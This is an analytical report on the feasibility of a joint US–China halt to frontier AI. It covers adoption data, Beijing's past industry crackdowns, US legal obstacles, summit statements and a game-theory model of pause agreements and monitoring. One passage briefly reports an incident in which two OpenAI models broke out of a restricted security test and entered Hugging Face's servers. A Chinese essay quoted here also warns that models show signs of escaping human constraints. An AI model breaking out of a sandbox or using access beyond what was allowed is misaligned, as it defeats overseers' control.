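The clearest recent figure for AI use among American firms is 78 per cent. It comes from a survey summarised in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia put the same questions to representative samples of firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers replied. Across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 per cent of firms used some form of AI. The most common use was generating text with language models, which 41 per cent of firms did.

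The American figure of 78 per cent comes from a survey with a known design, but the NDRC's similar claim of more than 80 per cent for China's undefined "key industries" does not. MIIT's rate of above 30 per cent is a better Chinese figure, but it covers only manufacturers, while the American survey covers many sectors. The four-country survey did not include China. Until someone asks Chinese firms the same questions, the gap between 78 and 30 per cent doesn't show which country's firms use AI more.

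Soto and colleagues recommend the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey for tracking changes over time. The share of surveyed firms that report using AI has been rising, and larger firms are generally more likely to use AI.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity has been small. In the four-country survey, executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. About 3,000 American employees in a separate survey averaged 1.8 hours, less than 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. About 89 per cent of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90 per cent saw no effect on employment.

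Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10 per cent of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI, which is close to the 9 per cent of Chinese firms that Accenture found were getting significant value from it. Furman's figure is a rough guess and Accenture asked only 163 firms, but both suggest that a small minority get most of the benefit. Firms in that minority may well rely on AI, while losing today's AI would be an inconvenience for the rest.

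American executives expect much more from the next three years. On average they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 2.3 per cent and cut employment by 1.2 per cent, which would leave output about 1.1 per cent higher. This is nearly twice the effect on GDP that Furman finds for the build-out and share prices together, so expected gains could matter more to Washington than current spending. But some of these gains could come from existing models, which a basic halt would leave in place. Employees expect a smaller productivity gain of 0.9 per cent and think that AI will slightly increase employment at their firms.

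Americans also seem more likely than Chinese people to use AI, though the size of the gap depends on the method. Microsoft estimated that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans and 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used it in November 2025. CSIS calculates that China would still have about 150 million users at these rates, compared with 58 million in the United States. Microsoft's method probably undercounts Chinese users in particular. Surveys find higher rates in both countries. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 55 per cent of Americans used generative AI in August 2025, including 37 per cent of workers. CNNIC put China's rate at 42.8 per cent four months later, but its population figure includes small children and the very old, which lowers the rate.

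Bank data in Knightley's article suggest that only 2 to 3 per cent of American households pay for AI subscriptions, typically $20 to $30 a month. American households, like Chinese ones, would lose little in a basic halt.

Federal and military use is difficult to compare with the Chinese evidence. Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined ceiling of $800 million can't fairly be compared with the $535.5 million in stated value that CSET found in two years of PLA notices, because a ceiling only permits spending, while the notices record awards and leave out secret ones. The American contracts count as "announced". They show that the Pentagon contracted directly with the frontier laboratories,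 whereas the PLA notices mostly show other companies installing models that anyone can download. A halt might therefore disturb American military plans more directly, but contracts alone can't show whether any American unit relies on these models.

### Frontier-led America, application-led China?

Many analysts think the United States is betting on ever stronger models while China applies the ones it has. CSIS cites a version of this view from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who argue that the pursuit of general intelligence is distracting American companies. In *Measuring China's AI Diffusion Velocity Lead Over the US*, Sun (2026) assumes AI is spreading faster in China and asks why China earns less from it. If this view is right, a halt on frontier training would take away what America depends on and leave China mostly unaffected.

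The spending figures partly support this, since the United States spends a much larger share of its GDP on data centres than China does. US share prices also reflect hopes for AI that go well beyond current profits. China's AI+ plan is mostly about applications.

The evidence on use supports the argument much less. CSIS compares two surveys. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones used generative AI, while a 2025 McKinsey survey found almost no difference between Greater China and North America. Microsoft's estimates put Americans well ahead. China clearly leads in factory robots, with about 2 million to America's 393,700 in 2024, but most of those robots don't need a frontier model.

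Chinese laboratories, like American ones, say they are pursuing more than applications. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews since 2023 that the company's aim is artificial general intelligence. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called general intelligence a certainty and said that the final goal was AI that surpasses people. Such statements are easy to make and help to attract investors, but investors have put money behind them. They valued DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue, which makes little sense unless they expected much better products. In a halt, these companies would lose as much of their purpose as OpenAI or Anthropic would.

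China's growth also depends on frontier AI. Capital Economics attributes more than half of China's growth between the first and second quarters of 2026 to AI, directly or indirectly, compared with about a third of American growth over the past year. One quarter of data is too little to prove that China depends on AI more than the United States does. But much of China's gain probably came from exports to foreign data centres, and those exports would fall during a halt.

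The contrast probably exaggerates how much in the United States depends on stronger models. Furman told Yicai that even if models stopped improving, people are using only a fraction of what they can already do. If so, many American data centres could cover their costs by serving existing models to more customers. American firms can also use Chinese models, as Airbnb does with Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, according to CSIS. This is still unusual. Carollo and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 6 per cent of businesses use the platforms associated with open models.

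The contrast therefore applies more to the two countries' investors and government plans than to their laboratories or users. Both countries have laboratories that need stronger models to justify their valuations. The main difference is that American investment in AI is several times larger relative to the economy, and far more of any loss on it could reach consumer spending through falling share prices.

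The four grades do not capture this difference, because "in use" covers both a small commitment and a very large one. The table below lists infrastructure spending under wider use, but some of it also pays for training stronger models.

| Object of dependence | China | United States | Readings still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already deployed | In use (December 2025): 42.8% of the population had used generative AI within six months | In use (January 2026): 78% of firms used some AI | Output lost in outages; firms' ability to return to old methods; current Census Bureau rate; comparable government and military use |
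| Wider use of existing models | In use (2026 forecast): AI infrastructure spending of about 0.7% of GDP | In use (third quarter of 2026): data-centre and equipment spending of about 2.5% of GDP, including ordinary computers | Division of spending between training models and serving customers |
| Stronger models | In use (August 2026): four laboratories had raised 179bn yuan in eight months | In use (November 2026): Anthropic had sold shares to the public | Defaults or dismissals caused by a delay; share of company values that depends on future models |

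## Test whether either government could stop anyway

Growing dependence on AI rules out a joint halt only if one of the governments cannot stop the work or will not accept the losses from stopping it. China's government has cut back large, profitable industries three times since 2020, and it accepted much heavier economic losses in the pandemic lockdowns. An American president has less freedom to cut back an industry, because Congress or a judge can block the attempt. Neither government has said it wants to halt frontier AI, so the evidence on willingness is mostly what officials say about safety.

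### Three industries that Beijing cut back

In July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council ordered companies that tutored children in core school subjects to become non-profits. The companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, take foreign investment, or teach at weekends or during school holidays. Reuters put the industry at about $120 billion, or roughly 0.7 per cent of China's GDP that year. The core AI industry's revenue is about 0.9 per cent of GDP today, so tutoring was nearly as large relative to the economy.

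The order took effect quickly. When news of it leaked on 23 July, the American-listed shares of two of the largest companies, New Oriental and TAL, fell 54 and 71 per cent in a day. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, later said the company dismissed 60,000 people in 2021. The education ministry counted about 124,000 centres teaching school subjects before the ban and fewer than 10,000 by February 2022.

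Parents still wanted tutoring, and many hired unregistered tutors, whom nobody can count reliably. New Oriental survived by moving into live-streamed shopping, courses for students going abroad and classes outside the school curriculum. Its revenue in the year to May 2024 was $4.3 billion, about the same as in the year before the ban, but most of the small centres never reopened.

Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to earn coins by solving numerical puzzles, was a much smaller business. China had about 44 per cent of the world's mining power in May 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by their internet addresses. That month a State Council committee promised a crackdown, and provincial governments began cutting off the mines' electricity. Sichuan gave 26 mines two days to close. By July the Cambridge researchers could find no mining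 in China. The lost income was at most several billion dollars a year, less than 0.1 per cent of GDP, and many miners recovered part of it by shipping their machines abroad.

In September 2021 the Cambridge figure for China jumped back to 22 per cent. The researchers thought many miners had probably kept working over the summer and hidden their location. In November 2025, with the ban still in force, Reuters reported that China again had about 14 per cent of the world's mining power, helped by cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some inland provinces.

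The campaign against technology platforms lasted longer and affected larger companies. In November 2020, two days before the payments company Ant Group was due to list, regulators stopped it from selling about $37 billion of shares. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 and the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022, and for months they approved no new video games. Alibaba's shares lost about 80 per cent of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Regulators were trying to discipline these companies rather than close them, and most of the companies' services kept running.

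Beijing reversed this campaign as the economy weakened. In April 2022 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, promised support for platforms. Regulators closed the Ant case with a final fine in July 2023, just after youth unemployment reached 21 per cent. In February 2025 Xi met business leaders including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. The leadership tolerated the losses for about two years, but private investors remained cautious for longer.

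### Would the same methods work on AI?

Beijing would probably find a halt to frontier training easier to enforce than the tutoring ban. Only a few Chinese companies train the strongest models, and they need large data centres that draw power from a state-run grid. Developers already have to register public generative AI services with the internet regulator. During the 2025 university entrance exam, the authorities made companies switch off AI functions across the country. Secret military laboratories would be harder for outsiders to check, but Chinese leaders could order them to stop too.

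It is much less certain that the leadership would want to stop. When the state moved against tutoring, mining and the platforms, its leaders were not calling any of them a growth engine or a military need. The platforms came closest, because the Internet+ campaign had promoted them in 2015, and Beijing went back to supporting them once growth became urgent. AI now has the political support that the platforms had lost by 2020. A halt would also hurt people with more influence than those hurt by the earlier campaigns. Private and foreign shareholders took much of the losses then, but a halt to frontier AI would also affect local officials who have put money into computing centres, and the armed forces.

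Beijing was also able to act alone in all three cases. After the mining ban, the American share of world mining power rose from 17 per cent in April 2021 to 35 per cent in August, but Chinese leaders had little reason to mind. They would mind very much if American laboratories took over the work that Chinese ones had given up. The earlier campaigns are therefore good evidence that Beijing could carry out its side of an agreement, but they are little evidence of whether it would trust Washington to do the same.

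The mining ban might reassure American negotiators less, because China's central government either could not enforce it or had stopped trying. Cambridge researchers estimated in 2025 that bitcoin mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year worldwide. If China's 14 per cent of mining power used the same share of the electricity, that would be about 19 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.2 gigawatts of continuous power, enough to run more than a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A secret AI programme would be harder to hide than mining, because a frontier training run needs chips with fast connections, while miners can scatter their machines over hundreds of sites.

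### American powers and obstacles

A president could order a halt, but an executive order can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress provides. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. A president who simply ordered American laboratories to stop training models would risk the same result.

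Existing US laws would be hard to use for a halt. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Reporting a run is much less demanding than cancelling it, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions that involve a foreign interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. That could cover foreign investors and perhaps imported chips, but the law is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the law did not authorize Trump's tariffs. Export controls can keep chips or models from leaving the country, but they don't restrict domestic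 use.

The closest American parallel to an emergency halt may be the 2010 ban on deepwater drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and within a month a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the ban because the department had not justified its breadth. The department issued a new order in July and lifted it in October. A determined administration can therefore keep an industry stopped for months while it argues in court. But the federal government has no authority over AI training comparable to the clear legal authority it had over drilling in federal waters.

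Congress could fix this with a law that bans training above a set limit and pays for inspectors. The bill would probably need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and a formal treaty would need two thirds of the senators voting. Companies could still sue, and might argue that writing and publishing a model is protected speech or that the government owed them compensation for data centres they could no longer use as planned. A compensation claim would not necessarily block a halt, but it could move part of the cost from investors to taxpayers.

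AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports stronger rules. Large technology companies also wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That vote preserved the states' right to regulate AI, which is a much smaller step than stopping the industry.

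The United States stopped nuclear test explosions, an important part of developing nuclear weapons, alongside its rivals. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in 1991. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests in 1992, which Bill Clinton extended. China held its last declared test in 1996, the same year that it and the United States signed a treaty banning all such tests. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and China has never ratified it, but the American moratorium lasted for more than three decades.

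The halt in nuclear testing is closer to an AI halt than anything in the Chinese record, because each country had to consider what the others would do. It was also easier than an AI halt would be. Instruments around the world can detect most nuclear explosions, the United States had already run more than 1,000 tests, and its laboratories could keep studying their weapons with simulations. Even so, American officials have accused China of small secret tests. With AI, the two governments would be giving up a technology that is still improving rapidly and has a large commercial market, and they would have no equivalent of a seismometer to detect violations.

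### A lawsuit and a six-week delay

People outside the US federal government can also try to slow AI. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

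Courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice under these laws, so the request is legally possible. But plaintiffs can file a lawsuit without a judge's agreement. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear hasn't happened yet. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies they sued, leaving Chinese laboratories free to continue, and Washington would probably face strong pressure to override it.

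On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment (efforts to make the model behave as intended) and said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. This is good evidence that a leading laboratory can postpone its main project by choice, even when it sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier.

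Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of the seven-month lead that Finke gives the United States over China, but it applies to only one company. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic can also end it at any time. An open-ended halt would be a much harder test, since investors can accept a late product more easily than a cancelled one. If several laboratories agreed to stop, they could face antitrust claims, which is one reason a government would have to be involved.

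### What Chinese officials have written about losing control

Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually direct warning about AI in its 16 November 2026 issue. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide, a writer using the name Qing Yuan says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The writer adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people don't expect and might even threaten human survival.

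According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is also less precise than the English, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of progress.

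Qing Yuan gives the warning one sentence in a longer list of dangers and does not ask anyone to slow down. The list also includes faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for using export controls and excluding others from small clubs, and says that falling trust between the major powers has made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. By this account, a halt would have to overcome the same distrust that already hinders much easier forms of cooperation.

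On 27 November, the journal's website followed up on the essay with a commentary on remedies, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). It calls for "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also wants industry to have room to experiment. Because a broad agreement is unlikely soon, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, where countries can cooperate without limiting frontier training.

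An earlier commentary on the same website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), more directly rejects the idea of stopping. It discusses an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which two of its models broke out of a restricted security test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong blames the incident partly on American policy for leaving too much to the market. Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk and wants leading companies to proceed with caution, but insists that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. A Chinese official could likewise take the danger seriously and still conclude that Chinese laboratories should keep developing AI.

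Some of those laboratories are moving away from a halt. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself a very plain idea. Beijing could start acting on Qing Yuan's warning by restricting this kind of research, but it has announced no such restriction.

On 3 November the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The State Council had planned to send lawmakers a draft AI law in both 2023 and 2024 but did not. New laws could let regulators refuse permission for a large training run, which would be useful in a halt. They could also set product standards that make companies and hospitals more confident about buying AI. The second purpose is at least as likely,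 because the NDRC coordinates the AI+ initiative.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 but reached no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. At their September summit in Washington, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

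The September announcement is the best-supported result, because each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which match closely. Each describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's new term, "Super Intelligence", where the State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz reported that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term. Its absence from the Chinese text is a small but useful reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed.

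Even the parts that match commit the governments to very little. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such tests could eventually help inspectors, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

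The evidence from Shenzhen is weaker. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account of the 19 November meeting, Xi says the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua reports that both sides agreed on an action plan for the wider relationship but does not list AI among the things they agreed on.

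Trump's position seemed to shift within a day. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his warning during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but did not describe them. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity, so the remark may mean he has become more open to limits. He could equally have meant the incident channel, which already existed on paper.

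Bessent then gave the most specific account of an agreement, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In the CNBC interview, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A joint halt would prevent them from extending it.

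In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. This suggests that Beijing is willing to record such a commitment when it has accepted one. Its silence about Bessent's version is therefore a reason to treat the wider military agreement as one side's account for now, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

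| Statement | Who has put it on record | Would it limit frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September 2026) | Both governments, in separate texts | No |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments, in separate texts | No |
| AI should stay under human control (November 2026) | China, as Xi's position | No; it names no limit |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump, speaking to reporters | Unknown; he gave no details |
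| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | No |

A signed joint text would rank above everything in the table, because neither government could later claim the other had misunderstood. On the four-grade scale, the dialogue and the incident channel count as "announced". Willingness to halt does not reach even that grade, because neither government has published a plan for a halt.

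### What would be a stronger signal

A government can easily talk about safety even if it has no intention of stopping. A stronger signal would be a step that such a government would be reluctant to take, and the simplest would be signing a joint text that sets a numerical limit on training. Even if the limit were well above today's largest runs, officials would have to settle how to count computation and which companies the rule covers. Laboratories in both countries would object at once, so the two leaders would be unlikely to sign it just for show.

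Regular technical meetings would help mainly by keeping the two governments talking. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and has practical value for both. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. But China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue would be stronger evidence of commitment if it continued through a similar dispute.

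Domestic law would be a more credible signal. China could include in its promised AI law the power to block large training runs, and then use it against a company such as Zhipu. Congress could give an American agency the same power. Each government would need this authority to keep its side of an agreement, and the other could read the law. A Chinese standard for labelling AI images or an American rule on testing chatbots would not count, because either country could adopt it while continuing to build more powerful AI.

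The two countries could also try out inspections before agreeing to a halt. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force in 1990. For AI, each side could let the other's inspectors into one commercial data centre to check what its chips were doing. The visits would expose some secrets and might fail, so a government that planned to reject any inspection would have little reason to offer one.

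A delay in AI development is evidence that a government is willing to stop only if the government ordered it while the company still had the chips and money to continue. A Chinese laboratory may postpone a model because it is short of chips, especially after Washington tightened its controls in November. An American company may delay a launch because its investors are nervous. The leaders' next chance to put something in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

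## Work out which side's window would close first

A halt needs both governments, so the window closes as soon as either decides that the drawbacks are too great. The United States has more money at stake in AI relative to the size of its economy, while China has more to fear from foreign inspectors. In November 2026 Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model that can be used to compare the effects of rising costs in two countries. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it is more useful for showing how an agreement could fail than for predicting when.

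### How far China trails

Gan's model has a leader and a follower, and the United States currently leads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Test scores make the race look closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Stanford's earlier figure was lower, so the two probably rest on different tests. Neither percentage shows how long China would need to catch up. If the best model scores 92 and its rival 89.5,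 the gap is 2.7 per cent whether the rival needs a month or a year to close it. The time matters more for a halt, because it affects how quickly one country must react if the other cheats.

A Chinese model can also beat some leading American models and lose to others. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews the 35 test results that Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model in July, all from tests Moonshot chose. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

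It is unclear whether the gap will grow or shrink. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects export controls and a crackdown on distillation to leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, rates China's prospects higher because it has dozens of strong developers, compared with three leading American ones. But having many good developers may not bring the best one closer to the frontier, particularly if they are all short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

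### Gan's model

In the model, each government either pauses or keeps developing stronger AI. Gan gives every combination a payoff in arbitrary units:

| | Follower pauses | Follower develops |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader develops | Leader gets 3.2, follower 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

These payoffs form a prisoners' dilemma. Each country does better by developing, whether the other halts (3.2 instead of 2.5) or develops (1.0 instead of 0.6). But if both develop, each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both halted.

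The payoffs come from four formulas:

- Both pause: (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d = 2.5
- Only this country develops: (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c = 3.2
- Both develop: (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c = 1.0
- Only the rival develops: (1 − p₁)Y − d = 0.6

Y is what survival is worth to the country (1 unit), and Z is the extra value of controlling advanced AI (4 units). χ is the country's share of that control if neither side breaks away (one half). The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country develops advanced AI, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do, which Gan sets at 10, 20 and 40 per cent. Developing reduces a country's total by c (0.8 units), and pausing reduces it by d (0.2 units). If both pause, for example, each country has a 90 per cent chance of keeping 3 units (1 for survival plus half of 4), which is worth 2.7, or 2.5 after subtracting 0.2 for the pause.

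A country gains 1.5 from cooperating, the difference between pausing together (2.5) and racing (1.0). Of this gain, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saving on development.

The temptation to cheat remains, so the countries need monitoring. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme. The rival has w months to find the programme and respond before the cheat's gain becomes decisive. The chance of catching the cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). If the cheat is caught in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both countries fall back to 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the rival would otherwise be left with 0.6.

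A country will comply if the 2.5 from pausing is at least as good as gambling between 3.2 and 1.0. That requires a 32 per cent chance of getting caught in time. The monitoring needed is

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

With 12 months to respond, m has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum, a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it. Cheating would be a bad bet, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that cared more about preventing a breakout than about making it a bad bet would want much more monitoring.

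Monitoring costs each country 27 units multiplied by m. Neither will pay more than its gain from cooperating, so the most either would accept is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Proposition 4 puts the two limits together. An agreement that both countries would accept and keep is possible if, and only if,

the larger of the two countries' ξ / w ≤ the smaller of their gains / 27.

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter the country that is harder to deter. The right side is the most monitoring that the country with less to gain will accept. Both countries therefore have to meet the condition, and a large gain for one cannot make up for a small gain for the other unless the country that gains more shares some of its gain. Even when both meet it, they might still race because each expects the other to.

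### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader. Early on, it gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to borrow as it catches up. During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. So a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

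The time available to catch a cheating follower falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. For an agreement to work, that time must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. It falls to that level at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating.

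Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan has no evidence for the values of Y and Z, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after catching a cheat, or if computing power doubles every three months. Slower growth in computing power would give the countries more time.

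The model also depends on what counts as a decisive gain. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but soon after the pause ended, the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the best human experts. So cheating is worth 3.2 to the follower only if it can use a temporary lead for something important, such as a cyber attack.

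### A worked example: one country's pause cost doubles

The calculations in this example are this reference's own, using Gan's formulas. If dependence on AI doubles one country's pause cost, d, from 0.2 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, that country gets 2.3 from pausing together, so its gain falls from 1.5 to 1.3. It will pay for less monitoring, at most 1.3 / 27 = 0.0481, and it is more tempted to cheat, since its ξ rises to ln(2.2 / 1.3) = 0.526.

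If this happens to the follower, the critical window becomes 0.526 / 0.0481, or about 10.9 months. The date can be checked against Gan's published figures, in which the time available to catch a cheating follower falls from 12.00 months at the start of the pause to 10.25 at month 6. Linear interpolation puts it at 10.9 months at about month 3.7. The agreement ends 15 months earlier than before.

If the leader's pause cost doubles instead, the leader will fund less monitoring, but the follower is no more tempted to cheat than before. The follower's critical window is 0.383 / 0.0481, or about 8.0 months. The time available to catch a cheating follower is 8.61 months at month 12 and 7.10 at month 18, so the agreement lasts until about month 14.6. The leader is more tempted to cheat, but the 12 months that Gan's baseline always allows for catching a cheating leader are still enough.

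The follower's cost matters more here mainly because of that fixed 12 months. Gan also tries a version in which growing computing power makes the leader's cheating faster too, and a year's worth of full-speed progress is decisive. This changes the result:

| Pause cost | Last date if there are always 12 months to catch the leader | Last date if that time shrinks too |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.2 (Gan's figures) | Month 18.9 | Month 12.4 |
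| Follower's rises to 0.4 | Month 3.7 | Month 3.7 |
| Leader's rises to 0.4 | Month 14.6 | Month 2.2 |
| Both rise to 0.4 | Month 3.7 | Month 2.2 |

In the second version, a rise in the leader's cost does slightly more damage than a rise in the follower's. The model therefore cannot show whether growing dependence in China or in the United States would shorten an agreement more. The answer depends on how fast a secret American programme could gain a decisive advantage, which nobody knows.

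For two governments that have not signed an agreement, whether one can start at all matters more. In the model, an agreement can't start once either country's pause cost passes about 0.44. This limit is the same for the leader and the follower, so the window closes when the first of them passes it.

On a simple comparison of benefits and costs, Gan's numbers favor pausing together over racing until the pause cost reaches 1.7. The limit falls to about a quarter of that because an agreement must also pay for monitoring and remove the temptation to cheat, so two governments could both believe a halt was worth its cost and still be unable to agree on one.

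### American markets

The argument that the United States would reach its limit first is financial. Relative to GDP, the United States spends about two to four times as much as China on data centres and their equipment, depending on what is counted. If China's pause cost were 0.2 and the American pause cost were larger in the same proportion, the American figure would be between about 0.4 and 0.8, and over most of that range no agreement could start. This conversion is crude, because many data centres would keep earning money during a halt and nobody knows how many dollars make one of Gan's units. But it shows that the difference between the two economies is large enough to matter.

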